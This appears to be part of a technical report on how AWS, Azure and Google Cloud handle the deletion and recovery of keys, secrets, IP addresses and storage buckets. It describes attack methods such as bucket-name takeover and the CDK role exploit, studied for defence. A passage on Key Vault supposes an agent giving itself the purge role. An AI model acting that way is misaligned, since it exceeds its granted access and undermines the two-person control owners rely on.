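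That evening, an administrator reboots the machine. The data key stays in the hardware only while the disk is attached, so the outcome depends on the kind of reboot. Restarting only the operating system normally keeps the machine on the same hardware with its disks attached, so the disk may remain usable. Stopping the machine and starting it again usually moves it to different hardware, which doesn't have the data key. AWS then needs the deleted KMS key to decrypt the stored copy of the data key. Without it, the machine can't use the disk again, and the files that the administrator could have copied to another disk that afternoon are lost.

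## How does Azure Key Vault protect deleted keys, and which delays can a caller skip?

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys, keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days by default, three times as long as AWS or Google Cloud does. But unless the owner has turned on a setting called purge protection, anyone with the right permission can make a second call to permanently delete the key before the 90 days are up.

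A vault holds keys, certificates and secrets (short confidential texts such as passwords). A customer can delete a single object or the whole vault, and deletion follows the same two steps in both cases.

### Delete, then purge

The delete call only soft-deletes the vault or object, which hides it but keeps it recoverable. According to Microsoft, the customer chooses a retention period of 7 to 90 days when creating the vault and can't change it afterwards. When the period ends, Key Vault purges, or permanently deletes, anything that nobody has recovered. A customer can skip the wait by sending a purge call.

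The customer can only list, recover or purge a soft-deleted key, so programs that need it start failing while there is still time to recover it. Purging early saves little money, because Azure doesn't charge for most soft-deleted objects. It only charges the monthly fee for a key in a hardware module if someone used the key in the last 30 days.

Purging requires a separate permission. Some vaults use access policies, an older system in which each vault lists who may do what. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* says that under these policies nobody has the purge permission by default, not even the owner of the vault or of the subscription (the Azure account that contains it). Other vaults use role-based access control, where administrators assign roles such as "Key Vault Purge Operator". In March 2026, Microsoft announced an API version that makes role-based access control the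 default for new vaults. The subscription's owner can generally purge an entire vault too, so an agent with the owner's credentials could delete and purge a vault without anyone else's approval.

A team can also easily grant the purge permission by accident. A sample command from Microsoft grants permission both to recover and to purge deleted keys. A team might copy it so that a colleague can recover keys at night, which would also let the colleague, or an agent using the colleague's credentials, purge them.

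Vault names are unique across all Azure customers. Microsoft reserves a deleted vault's name and keeps its DNS record until the retention period ends, so nobody can take the name while the owner can still recover the vault. A purge frees the name, and presumably another customer can then take it.

The name of a soft-deleted key also can't be reused within its vault. If a script responds to a missing key by creating a new one with the same name, the call fails. This prevents a new key, which couldn't decrypt the old data, from replacing the old one unnoticed. However, someone who only wants to clear the error can purge the old key to free the name.

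Recovering a vault restores its keys and secrets, but the customer has to recreate its role assignments, which record who may use the vault, and its subscriptions to Event Grid, a service that notifies other programs of changes. Suppose an Azure SQL database has access to its key through a role assignment. If a team recovers the vault after 15 minutes but needs another hour to work out who had which role, it misses the 30-minute limit for automatic recovery and must recover the database by hand. A saved list of role assignments would make R, the response time, much shorter.

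### Soft delete on every vault

Soft delete was optional when Microsoft introduced it in 2016. Valon_Kolica (2020) announced in *Breaking Change*, a post on Microsoft's forum, that it would be on for all vaults by the end of that year, but Microsoft later moved the date to February 2025. According to Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'*, which reproduces a security recommendation for Azure customers, Microsoft enabled soft delete on all vaults that month, and customers can no longer opt out or turn it off.

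Microsoft still warns in its instructions that deleting a key from a vault without soft delete is permanent, and still explains how to turn soft delete on. The warning may be left over from before 2025. The owner of an old vault can run a single command to display the vault's settings and check whether soft delete is on.

### Purge protection

While purge protection is on, Key Vault blocks any purge of the vault or its contents until the retention period ends. The customer can still recover deleted objects during that time. Microsoft states that no role or permission can override the setting and that nobody can turn it off, "including Microsoft". It also says the API property that controls the setting cannot be set to "false".

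Turning on purge protection is therefore also irreversible and takes only one call. Doing it by mistake causes little harm, because the vault works as before except that permanently deleting it takes longer.

As of October 2026, purge protection still appears to be optional and off by default. Microsoft's documentation describes it that way, and the list of changes to Key Vault up to March 2026 includes no new default. Palo Alto Networks' *Azure Key Vault Purge protection is not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, a rule for scanning customers' configuration files, also lists it as off by default and rates its absence as low severity.

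Many encryption keys have the protection anyway, because most Azure services that use keys from Key Vault, such as Storage, require it. Keys that a company uses only in its own programs are more likely to lack it, as are passwords and other secrets.

### The same two calls with purge protection off and on

Suppose an agent cleaning up a vault with a 90-day retention period mistakes a production key for a test key. At 9:00 on 1 June, it sends a delete call for the key, and a minute later it sends a purge call.

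If purge protection is off and the agent has the purge permission, both calls succeed, and the key is permanently deleted at 9:01 without the 90-day wait. Key Vault lets customers back up individual keys, but without a backup of this one, the data encrypted with it is lost. U, the time during which the deletion can be undone, is one minute.

If purge protection is on, the delete call still succeeds and programs that need the key still fail, but Key Vault rejects any purge call until the retention period ends. The owner can recover the key until 30 August. The team in the earlier example, which needed eight days to notice and undo a mistake, would have 82 days to spare. But purge protection doesn't lengthen the retention period. If the vault's creator had chosen 7 days, Key Vault would have purged the key on 8 June, a day before the team would have recovered it.

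Without the purge permission, the agent couldn't have completed the second call in either case. Microsoft suggests reserving permanent deletion for a separate, trusted role, so that it takes two people to destroy a key. This works as long as nobody changes the permissions. An agent that can assign roles could give itself that role, and an administrator in a hurry might grant it to the agent.

### Enforced and skippable delays

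A delay is enforced if the service applies it to every caller, and skippable if a caller with enough permission can end it early. The same 90-day delay is enforced in a vault with purge protection and skippable in a vault without it. In the condition for recovery, D + R < U, an enforced delay sets a minimum for U. If the delay is skippable, U can be as short as the time between the delete call and the purge call.

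Customers can shorten the wait before AWS deletes a KMS key, but not to less than 7 days. Google Cloud enforces the whole waiting period that the key's creator chose.

A delay that callers can skip still protects against slips. Someone who mistypes a name and deletes the wrong key has no reason to purge it, and will probably recover it once programs start to fail. The delay helps much less when the caller is acting on a false belief. An agent that mistakes a production vault for one left over from an old test has as much reason to purge it as to delete it.

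Suppose that one deletion in 100 is a mistake. If callers purged one deleted key in 100, regardless of whether the deletion was a mistake, only one deletion in 10,000 would be both mistaken and permanent. But an agent instructed to clean up completely might purge everything it deletes, which would raise the figure to one in 100, the same as if there were no second step.

### Imported key material at AWS

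AWS customers who import their own key material can delete it without deleting the KMS key. The KMS key keeps its identifier and policy but has no material to encrypt with. According to AWS's *DeleteImportedKeyMaterial*, this deletion has no waiting period. The key's state changes to "Pending import", and the key stays unusable until the customer imports the same material again.

AWS's *Delete imported key material* recommends deleting the material to stop the use of a key quickly but temporarily. If the owner kept no copy of the material, the loss is immediate and permanent.

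The owner may need copies of several sets of key material. A symmetric key can accumulate sets as the customer rotates it, and deleting any set that is permanently associated with the key makes the whole key unusable. If the caller doesn't specify a set, AWS deletes the current one. Customers can also give imported material an expiry date, after which AWS deletes it automatically, so an owner who has mislaid the copy can lose the key without anyone sending a delete call.

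Data keys already in use keep working for a while, as they do after a scheduled deletion, so an attached disk may appear to work normally.

The waiting period for the KMS key doesn't protect the imported material either, because a caller can delete the material while the key is pending deletion. Cancelling the key's deletion then restores the key without its material, which the owner has to reimport from a copy.

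### Why a copy can't replace a deleted symmetric key

If AWS deletes the KMS key itself after the waiting period, whether the owner can still use a saved copy of the key material depends on the type of key.

For symmetric keys, the metadata that AWS binds into every ciphertext makes the copy useless. In simplified form:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key material, metadata of the KMS key, data)

AWS needs both the same key material and the same metadata to decrypt the data. If someone deleted only the material, the KMS key still has the metadata, so importing the material again makes decryption possible again. A new KMS key has different metadata, so decryption fails even with the same material. AWS presents this as a security feature because it guarantees that only the KMS key that encrypted the data can decrypt it.

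AWS adds no such metadata to the standard ciphertexts, signatures and authentication codes it produces with asymmetric and HMAC keys, so a new KMS key with the same material can replace the old one. The owner can also use the material outside AWS. But the new KMS key has a different identifier, so the owner has to write a new key policy, recreate any aliases and update the permissions that refer to the old key.

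For a symmetric key, the more dangerous call therefore depends on whether the owner has a copy of the key material. If so, deleting the KMS key is more dangerous, because the owner can reverse the deletion of the material at any time but loses the data for good once the KMS key's waiting period ends. Without a copy, deleting the material is more dangerous, because the data is lost immediately, while the owner has at least 7 days to cancel the deletion of the KMS key.

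### Import-only keys at Google Cloud

Google Cloud lets customers create import-only keys, which accept only key material from outside. These are the only keys whose creator can set the waiting period to zero. With that setting, one call destroys a key version immediately.

A customer who kept a copy of the key material can import it again into the destroyed version, even if there was no delay before destruction. The key is lost immediately only if its creator set the delay to zero and the copy has since gone missing.

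### Deleting secrets

Companies often keep passwords and access tokens in a separate service from keys, with different rules. AWS Secrets Manager normally keeps a deleted secret recoverable for 30 days, though the caller can shorten this to as few as 7. AWS's *DeleteSecret* also includes an option called ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery, which skips the recovery period. This option is part of the ordinary delete call and needs the same permission, so anyone who can schedule a secret for deletion can also delete it permanently unless a policy adds a condition. Azure requires a second call and a second permission to skip the delay.

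AWS normally reports an error if a caller tries to delete a secret that doesn't exist, but forced deletion skips this error, so a caller who mistypes the name may believe that the deletion worked. Replicas in other regions have no recovery period even when deletion isn't forced, though AWS refuses to delete the primary secret until the customer has removed the replicas.

By default, Google Secret Manager destroys a version of a secret as soon as it receives the request, and this can't be undone. Google Cloud's *Destroy a secret version* therefore advises customers to disable the version first and watch how their programs behave. According to *Delay destruction of secret versions*, an administrator can set a delay of 1 to 1,000 days for each secret. A destroy request then only disables the version and schedules its destruction, and an administrator can restore it until the delay ends. Google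 also sends a notification if the customer has set up a channel for it. Google introduced the notification with the delay because administrators had lacked useful alerts about attempts to destroy critical secrets.

The delay stops people whose role only lets them manage versions from destroying one immediately, but an administrator can remove the delay with one call and destroy the version with another. The delay applies only to single versions. If someone deletes the whole secret, or the secret expires, Google destroys all its versions immediately, even if the delay is 1,000 days. Google's website makes users type the secret's ID before destroying a version, but a program calling the API doesn't have to confirm anything.

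Losing a secret is often less serious than losing a key. If the secret is a database password, an administrator can set a new one and update the programs that use it. But some programs store their own encryption keys as secrets, and losing one of those is as permanent as destroying a KMS key.

The table compares these delays as of October 2026.

| Deletion | Delay | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
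| AWS KMS key | 7 to 30 days | Nobody can go below 7 days |
| AWS imported key material | None | No delay to skip |
| Google Cloud key version | 24 hours to 120 days, set at creation | Nobody |
| Google Cloud import-only key version | 0 to 120 days, set at creation | Nobody |
| Azure vault or key, purge protection on | 7 to 90 days, set at creation | Nobody |
| Azure vault or key, purge protection off | 7 to 90 days, set at creation | Anyone with the purge permission |
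| AWS secret | 7 to 30 days | Normally anyone who can delete the secret |
| Google Cloud secret version, default | None | No delay to skip |
| Google Cloud secret version, with a delay | 1 to 1,000 days | An administrator, or anyone who can delete the whole secret |

### The case for skipping a delay

Some customers have good reasons not to wait, such as a legal duty to erase data. European data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to have their personal data erased without undue delay. If a company erases data by destroying the key that encrypts it, the company can still recover the key, and so the data, during a 90-day retention period. Google recommends its 30-day default for keys but accepts regulatory requirements as a reason to choose a different period.

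Destroying a key also quickly makes every encrypted copy of the data unreadable, including copies the owner can't find. Suppose an intruder has stolen a company's encrypted files and gained access to its Azure account. If the company soft-deletes the key, the delay before permanent deletion gives an intruder with permission to recover the key time to restore it and read the files.

Testing is a more everyday reason to purge a vault. An automated test may create a vault, delete it and need the same name an hour later, and purging frees the name. AWS describes the same problem with secrets. Customers can't reuse a deleted secret's name on the AWS website until the recovery period ends, and AWS gives forced deletion as the solution.

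Customers who use purge protection have to settle these questions when they set up each vault. They can leave it off for test vaults, or have each test use a new name. A company that must erase data by a deadline can keep the keys that encrypt the data in a separate vault with a 7-day retention period, and delete them a week before the deadline. It can also delete the encrypted data, which purge protection doesn't prevent.

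The company can revoke the intruder's permissions, but it can't destroy a key in a protected vault until the retention period ends. A customer who may need to destroy a key within minutes is better off with imported key material at AWS or an import-only key with no waiting period at Google, provided they can also destroy their own copy. With either option, an agent with the same permission could mistakenly destroy the key in the service just as quickly.

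An exception for emergencies would weaken purge protection, because a justified purge call looks the same as a mistaken or malicious one. If a security officer could override the setting, so could an agent or intruder with the officer's credentials. Microsoft designed purge protection to guard against malicious insiders, who may well be administrators.

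## Can a released static IP address be recovered?

An AWS customer who releases a static IP address by mistake can ask for it back, and may get it if no other account has taken it. Azure rules out recovery once the address is deleted. At Google Cloud, recovery depends on whether a machine was still using the address. None of the three providers documents a waiting period for addresses like the one that protects encryption keys.

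### Recovering an Elastic IP address at AWS

AWS calls its static addresses Elastic IP addresses. It keeps charging for an address while the machine that uses it is stopped, so anyone cutting costs has an obvious reason to release idle addresses.

The effect of AWS's *ReleaseAddress* call depends on the type of virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's private network inside AWS. In a default VPC, the call detaches the address from its machine and then releases it, so one call can take the address away from a running server. In any other VPC, somebody must detach the address first, or the call returns an error. The call's DryRun option checks only whether the caller has permission to release the address, not whether anything still depends on it.

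To recover a released address, the former owner sends an allocation request that specifies it (for example, 203.0.113.3). According to AWS's *How do I recover the public IP address or Elastic IP address*, this works only through the API or a command-line tool, not the AWS website. The request needs the address itself rather than the allocation ID used to release it. A team that has only the ID can usually find the address in its own DNS record or on a partner's allowlist.

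A full quota can block the recovery of a released address. Suppose an agent mistakenly releases an address at a company that is using its full quota, and an employee allocates a new one to restore service. The new address fills the quota, so a request for the old one fails until the company releases the replacement. It is better to request the old address first.

A recovered address comes back without its tags, the labels customers use to record details such as a resource's owner or purpose. The customer should restore them quickly, because a cleanup script that looks for untagged addresses might release the address again.

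It isn't clear whether the former owner can recover an address that another customer has taken and later released. One AWS page rules out recovering an address that "has been allocated" to another account, while a second page mentions only addresses that are currently allocated to another account. A failed request does no harm, so it makes sense to keep trying.

Customers can't recover the temporary public addresses that AWS assigns automatically. When a customer stops a machine and starts it again, AWS picks a new address at random from the pool. AWS also doesn't let customers turn a temporary address into an Elastic IP address. A company that has given its partners a temporary address can lose it by stopping the machine overnight.

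### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's web console won't release a static address that a machine is using, but its API and command-line tool will. According to Google Cloud's *Reserve a static external IP address*, the machine then keeps the address until someone deletes the machine. A team that notices the mistake before then should be able to reserve the address again, because Google lets customers make a temporary address static while a machine is using it.

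The team may well not notice the release, because nothing stops working at first. If an agent releases a web server's address in June, and an administrator deletes the server and builds a larger one in September, the new server gets a different address. The administrator will probably look for the cause among September's changes.

A released static IP address returns to Google's pool immediately if no machine is using it. The former owner can't request that specific address, because Google Cloud only accepts requests for a specific address if the customer's own resources are already using it. In *I mistakenly deleted or released an external static IP*, ekowreel asked on Google's forum about recovering an address after 24 hours, because a purchased website theme was tied to it. The accepted answer was that customers can't choose their address, though they might receive the same one by chance.

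Microsoft warns that a deleted Azure public IP address can't be recovered. Azure only deletes an address after the customer has detached it, so removing one that is in use takes at least two calls. Azure chooses the number from a regional pool, even for a static address, according to *Public IP addresses* in the documentation for Azure in China. In *Public IP address o a VM in Azure changed*, Vilela (2023) asked for an old address back because outside systems could no longer connect to his machine. A Microsoft employee replied that neither the customer nor Azure Support can reassign a released address.

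Microsoft also warns that customers lose an IP address if they change it from static to dynamic. This affected only the older Basic addresses, which Microsoft scheduled for retirement in September 2025. The newer Standard addresses are always static.

### Addresses that don't return to the shared pool

Some organisations own blocks of IP addresses and have the provider use them for their cloud machines, an arrangement called bring your own IP. Pauley and McDaniel point out in *Cloud Squatting* that these addresses stay within the organisation. If an agent releases one, the service that used it goes down, but no other customer can take the address, and the organisation can assign it again. Most small firms don't own a block, so they can't use this arrangement.

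IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, removes the scarcity that makes providers reuse addresses. Google takes a regional static IPv6 address from the range of the customer's subnet (part of the customer's network), and the customer can specify the exact address when reserving it. As long as the subnet exists, the customer should be able to reserve a released address again.

The table shows the rules for IPv4, the older and scarcer kind, as of October 2026.

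| Address | Can the former owner ask for it again? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Elastic IP address | Yes, through the API or command line | Race loss |
| AWS automatically assigned address | No | Immediate loss |
| Google Cloud static address, in use | Yes, until somebody deletes the machine | None until then |
| Google Cloud static address, not in use | No | Immediate loss |
| Azure static address | No | Immediate loss |
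| Customer's own address | Yes, from its own block | Outage only |

### The chance that an address is still free

For an AWS customer, the chance of recovery depends on how quickly other customers draw addresses from the pool. Suppose the pool holds N free addresses and AWS picks one at random for each request. Each pick misses the released address with probability 1 − 1/N, so after k picks

chance that the address is still free = (1 − 1/N)^k ≈ exp(−k/N).

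The formula assumes that N stays roughly constant because customers return addresses about as fast as they take them.

AWS seems to give the former owner a short time to recover a released address before another customer can get it. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico et al., 2025) cites earlier measurements in which AWS chose addresses pseudo-randomly but waited 30 minutes before reusing any of them. AWS's instructions for releasing and recovering addresses don't mention this delay, so customers can't count on it.

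Suppose there are 1,000,000 free addresses and other customers take 20,000 an hour. These numbers are invented, since AWS doesn't publish the real ones. One hour after the 30-minute delay ends, the address has a 98% chance of still being free. That chance falls to 62% after a day, 24% after three days and 3% after a week. The team in the earlier example, which took eight days to notice and undo a mistake, would almost certainly be too late.

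Only the ratio k/N matters, and it probably varies a lot between regions. For *Cloud Strife* (2018), Borgolte, Fiebig and colleagues allocated an address in each AWS and Azure region roughly every two seconds for about five weeks in 2017, releasing each one immediately. In most AWS regions, they received the same address again within a day on average. If AWS picked addresses at random, this suggests that those regions had fewer than about 43,000 free addresses at the time. With 40,000 free addresses and 2,000 requests an hour, the chance of recovery after a day would be only 30%.

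A pool can also change size suddenly. In AWS's Sydney region, a large batch of new addresses appeared midway through the experiment. This helps a former owner because the same number of requests is spread over more addresses.

Real allocation may not be completely random either. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*, three million servers received 1.5 million different addresses. That was 56% of the available pool, which implies a pool of about 2.7 million. By a rough calculation, random allocation should have turned up about 67% of it. Other customers may have held some of the addresses throughout the study, which could explain the gap. Whatever the reason, some addresses were harder to get than the formula assumes, and others presumably easier.

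A provider may also tend to give customers their old addresses back. *How can I get new fresh Static IPs?*, a post on Google's forum, describes a company that consistently received the same addresses after releasing them. The company wanted new ones for security scanning, but this behavior would help someone who had released an address by mistake. This is a single anecdote, and Google doesn't promise to return released addresses.

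The formula also doesn't account for attackers who want one particular address. Borgolte and colleagues calculated that an attacker using AWS's interface at its maximum speed could have obtained a given address within 2 to 61 seconds of its release. They didn't test this because it might have disrupted other customers. The 30-minute delay would now at least postpone such an attack.

### Who receives the old traffic

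If another customer gets the address first, that customer also receives traffic from any dangling references to it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* describes servers that ran in AWS's largest region, in Virginia, from March 2021. They received more than 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive material such as financial transactions, GPS locations and personal information. One financial company was sending transaction data between its own services, including to addresses it no longer controlled. Some mobile apps were still reporting their users' activity to services that had shut down.

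The researchers also found 5,446 exploitable domains, 23 of them among the 1,000 most popular. When they contacted the owners, they found ordinary causes, such as a lack of central control over who creates and releases cloud resources.

An earlier study by Borgolte and colleagues started with DNS records. They collected 130 million domains that pointed to addresses at AWS, Azure or DigitalOcean, and checked for 60 days whether anything responded at those addresses. Nothing responded for 702,180 domains, or about 0.5%, and the researchers counted their addresses as free. This is an upper bound because a firewall can make a working server look absent, though they argue that few servers would be hidden this way.

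The two totals differ so much because they measure different things. The 2018 figure includes every domain that seemed to point to a free address at three providers during the 60 days, even if no one else ever received that address. The later study counted a domain only if the study's own servers, all in one region, had received the address it pointed to, so its total is likely too low for AWS as a whole.

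In about 80% of the cases in the 2018 study, the owner had moved the service and updated the DNS record late. Another 17% were abandoned, and in 2% the domain pointed to both a current address and an old one. Most of the dangling records therefore belonged to services still in use, and the owners eventually corrected them.

The new holder of a released IP address can obtain a valid certificate for a domain whose DNS record still points there, and can still use it after the domain's owner corrects the record. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached a domain's real owner, but some authorities issue one to anybody who controls the server the domain points to. Borgolte and colleagues obtained a certificate this way for a domain of their own. At the time, certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free authority, lasted 90 days, and some others lasted up to three years.

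Allowlists seem to be less of a danger. A stranger who happens to receive the address can get past the partners' firewalls, but has no reason to know who the partners are and may still need a password. Pauley and colleagues call this attack exceedingly difficult and say nobody has yet observed it in practice. They see more risk when a well-known service admits many customers by IP address, because an attacker could try one address after another against it.

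Nobody yet knows how often attackers exploit reused addresses. Pauley and McDaniel's study showed only what data a tenant could receive, and they call it an open question whether anyone is collecting it. An ordinary customer may store some of it without noticing.

The replacement address has previous owners too. *Cloud Watching* (2023) analysed traffic to decoy servers that the security company GreyNoise runs at five cloud providers in 23 countries. Addresses that had once hosted services listed by Shodan or Censys, two search engines for internet-connected systems, received 7 times more exploits than addresses that never had. Websites may also block an address because an earlier holder sent spam from it. A company that loses an address it has used for years may therefore get one with a worse reputation.

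### Changing how providers reuse addresses

After the study in Virginia, the researchers notified Amazon and other large providers, which began warning customers and revising their recommended practices. Amazon also planned mitigations. Three years later, Pauley and colleagues still described random allocation as the major providers' policy.

One alternative is tagging, in which the provider records who released each address and offers it to that customer first. This would help an Azure or Google customer recover an address released by mistake, even without being able to request it by number. But an attacker who controls many accounts can get around tagging, because a new account has no old addresses to get back.

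The researchers therefore propose a policy called IP scan segmentation, which keeps the tags and tracks how long each customer usually holds an address. Customers who keep addresses for only a few minutes, as someone scanning the pool would, tend to receive addresses that others also held briefly, so they are less likely to get one that a company used for years and recently released. In simulations, the policy reduced attackers' success by 83.8% compared with the providers' current method. The result depends on assumptions about customer behavior, such as customers leaving a dangling reference behind 10% of the time.

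The provider could also use a queue, always handing out the address that has been free the longest. In the earlier example, with a million free addresses and 20,000 requests an hour, a newly released address would reach the front of the queue after 50 hours. Until then, the former owner would be certain to get it back if the provider accepted requests for it. With random allocation, the average time before somebody else takes an address is also about 50 hours, but 38% of released addresses are gone after one day. A queue would turn a race loss into something close to a deadline loss without requiring more addresses.

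The time available to recover a released address would depend on how many addresses are free. In the simulations, once customers were using more than about 97% of the pool at peak times, no policy could consistently hold a released address for even 30 minutes before reassigning it.

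## Who can take a storage bucket's name after it is deleted?

In Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, any customer can take the name of a deleted bucket, unless it is the reserved type of name that AWS introduced in March 2026. The former owner can recreate the bucket only while the name is still free, and the new bucket will be empty. At Google Cloud, an owner who loses the name can also lose the files.

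### Deleting an S3 bucket

S3 finds a bucket by its name alone, so a program that requests a file from "acme-downloads" gets whatever the name's current owner has put there. Names are unique only within each of AWS's four partitions: the standard regions, China, the US government cloud and the European Sovereign Cloud.

Customers can delete an S3 bucket only when it is empty, so they first have to delete every file in it, including any earlier versions that S3 has kept. AWS's *Emptying a general purpose bucket* warns that emptying a bucket can't be undone. A customer without a backup has therefore lost the data before the bucket is gone, and deleting the bucket puts only its name at risk. AWS's command-line tool can empty and delete a bucket in one command.

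A policy can block the second step. Buckets created by Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web applications, have a policy that denies deletion, so somebody must remove the policy before deleting the bucket. Customers can add the same policy to their own buckets.

According to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*, S3 queues a bucket for deletion, and AWS can't restore it once it is deleted. The name often becomes available within a few hours but may take 48 to 72 hours, according to AWS's *A conflicting conditional operation is currently in progress against this resource*. This delay exists because the change takes time to reach all regions. Unlike the waiting period for keys, it doesn't give the former owner a chance to get the bucket back.

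AWS recommends waiting at least 48 hours before recreating the bucket, which helps customers avoid an error message. Somebody who deleted a bucket by mistake should instead try to recreate it immediately and keep trying, because another customer could take the name while they wait. An error about a "conflicting conditional operation" means that S3 is still deleting the old bucket, and "BucketAlreadyExists" means that another account has the name.

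The delay doesn't reliably stop strangers from taking the name either. Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks deleted an S3 bucket and immediately created one with the same name in a different AWS account.

As with an Elastic IP address, the former owner of a bucket name can lose it to whoever claims it first. But the new owner has to request that specific name and can't receive it by chance. An obscure name may stay free for years because no one else wants it, while an attacker watching for a name could take it as soon as S3 releases it.

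AWS advises customers to empty an unwanted bucket but keep it, and to block requests to it if necessary. The customer no longer pays to store the files, and nobody else can take the name. If a program turns out to need the bucket, the owner can restore the files from a copy without changing any references to it.

### Programs that still read from the bucket

The study mentioned earlier, watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* (February 2025), shows how many programs can keep requesting files from buckets that no longer exist. The firm says it got the idea from a broken link on a security company's website, which led to a missing bucket. In November 2024, it began searching for similar references in places such as source code, documentation and deployment instructions. It concentrated on buckets that governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects seemed to have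 owned.

When watchTowr found an interesting name, it created the bucket by typing the name into AWS's website. The roughly 150 buckets cost just over $400, including the logs. For each request, watchTowr recorded the requested file and the sender's IP address, but it didn't supply the file.

The requests came from government networks in countries including the US, the UK, Poland and South Korea, and from military networks, banks, universities and a major payment card network. They were for software updates, programs, virtual machine images and templates for building cloud infrastructure. Some VPN appliances, which give employees remote access to a company's network, requested their own configuration from one of the buckets, so anyone who controlled that bucket could control the appliances.

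More than a million requests were for files that list the components of a program being built. Many projects had looked for these files in a bucket called "fabric-artifacts-private", which appears to have once been the official source of a crash-reporting tool. An attacker who controlled this bucket could have tried to insert malicious code into software that companies were building for their customers.

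Some of the references were years old. Almost 3,000 IP addresses requested files for Houseparty, a social network that stopped working in 2021. Another bucket, "mozilla-games", disappeared from its project's documentation in March 2015, but programs were still requesting files from it more than nine years later. Its owner may have deleted it after 2015, so the name may not have been available that whole time.

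A malicious replacement for a requested file might not have run, because many programs check a digital signature before they install anything. An antivirus company's abandoned bucket received many requests from apt and yum, two tools that install software on Linux. Both check signatures, so watchTowr didn't consider the bucket an exploitable weakness. Sparkle, an update tool for Mac applications, checks that an update comes from the original developer. But by default it doesn't check a signature on the file that announces the update, so an attacker could have used a false announcement to persuade users to download malware themselves.

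In other cases, nothing would have stopped an attacker. watchTowr found a public script that downloaded a program from one of the buckets and packed it into software for virtual machines without checking it.

The total of eight million requests also overstates the number of potential victims, because one computer can send many requests. A computer that checks for an update every hour sends about 1,440 in two months. Some requests may have come from programs that only test whether links work. The sender of one request for a virtual machine image called itself a "box verifier", though watchTowr took it for somebody building a machine. watchTowr also chose buckets that looked interesting, so the average of about 53,000 requests per bucket probably isn't typical of abandoned buckets. The firm sells a service that looks for exposures like these, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

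Attackers have used the method, however. In 2023 the security company Checkmarx found that someone had taken over a recently abandoned bucket and used it to poison "bignum", a JavaScript package, according to TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*.

AWS responded that its services were "operating as expected" and that customers had deleted buckets which other companies' applications still referenced. According to ITPro's *Abandoned S3 buckets could have caused a catastrophic supply chain attack*, it also complained that watchTowr hadn't notified it before starting the research. AWS took over almost all the buckets and blocked anyone from re-creating them.

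watchTowr returned a few buckets to their original owners, but only where it already had a relationship with the company. Otherwise, it couldn't easily tell whether it was giving the bucket to the right person. A company that loses a name by mistake may face the same problem when it asks for the name back, even if the new holder is honest.

### Programs that still write to the bucket

Programs may keep sending data to a bucket after it is deleted. AWS warns that logs from a load balancer, which spreads traffic across several servers, could go to the next owner of the bucket's name.

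In Google Cloud, Unit 42 researchers set up a service to write logs to a bucket, deleted the bucket and created a new one with the same name in a separate project that stood in for an attacker's. The logs arrived in the new bucket, and the logging settings still looked correct. The researchers got the same result with two other Google services, and at AWS with bucket replication and Amazon Data Firehose, which delivers streaming data.

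These tests simulated an intruder who had permission to delete the bucket. But Unit 42 notes that an attacker could get the same result if the owner deleted the bucket and forgot to remove the service that writes to it. Unit 42 hasn't found anyone using the technique in practice, and Google has since changed how such services interact with their target buckets.

This kind of loss can be hard to notice. While the name is free, attempts to write to the bucket presumably fail. When a stranger takes the name, the errors may stop, and an administrator could easily think the problem has resolved on its own. D, the time until somebody notices the mistake, could therefore be very long.

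### The missing CDK buckets

In one case, a deleted bucket could have let an attacker take over the former owner's entire AWS account. The AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK) is an open-source tool for describing cloud infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. During setup, it creates several roles, which are sets of permissions, and a bucket for the templates that AWS will build from. Aqua Security's *AWS CDK Risk* explains that the default name has a fixed pattern:

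cdk-hnb659fds-assets-[account number]-[region]

The string "hnb659fds" is the same for every customer who keeps the default settings, so anyone who knows a customer's account number and region can work out the bucket's name.

Some customers later deleted the bucket, perhaps to make room for another, because accounts had a default limit of 100. They left the roles in place, which made the following attack possible:

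1. The attacker creates the missing bucket in their own account and lets other accounts use it.
2. The customer runs the CDK again, and it uploads a template to the attacker's bucket.
3. The attacker's program adds a new administrator role to the template.
4. AWS builds everything in the template, including the new role, in the customer's account.

The attacker can then use that role to control the account. The customer could have prevented this by keeping an empty bucket.

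Aqua Security checked 38,560 well-known account numbers in three regions. It found the CDK in 782 accounts, and 81 of those (about 10%) were missing a bucket. AWS said that about 1% of CDK users were affected. AWS's figure is probably the better guide to CDK users in general, because Aqua Security's accounts weren't a random sample and AWS can presumably see all its customers. Both figures count customers who were exposed to an attack, whether or not one took place.

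Since CDK version 2.149.0, the role that uploads the templates can only upload them to buckets in the customer's own account. Customers who set up the CDK with an earlier version have to upgrade and run the setup again. AWS said it had contacted potentially affected customers and added a reminder to the tool, according to The Hacker News' *AWS Cloud Development Kit Vulnerability* (2024).

### Checking who owns a bucket

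Since 2020, S3 has offered a check called the bucket owner condition. A program adds the expected owner's account number to its request, and S3 rejects the request if the bucket belongs to a different account. If a stranger has taken the name "acme-invoices", the check stops the program from reading the stranger's files or sending the stranger new invoices.

The check only works if the program includes the account number in its request. To cover programs that leave it out, an administrator can write a similar rule into the permissions of the company's programs, much as AWS did for the CDK.

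Neither method helps people outside the company who follow an ordinary web link, because their browsers don't check which AWS account owns the bucket. Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, told TechTarget that he didn't consider such checks relevant to his company's research. Many of the requests in the study came from software that the former owners couldn't update.

AWS itself has released tools without the check. Its *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), published on 10 September, describes the flaw in two tools for AWS Security Agent, a service that uses AI to review code. The tools put customers' source code in a bucket whose name includes the account number. An attacker who had created that bucket first might have received the code and any credentials in it.

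This attack didn't require anyone to delete a bucket. AWS fixed the tools but warned that upgrading them doesn't release a name that somebody else has already taken, and the remedy for a deleted bucket has the same limit. As a precaution, customers can create the bucket themselves before they first use the tool.

### Account regional namespaces

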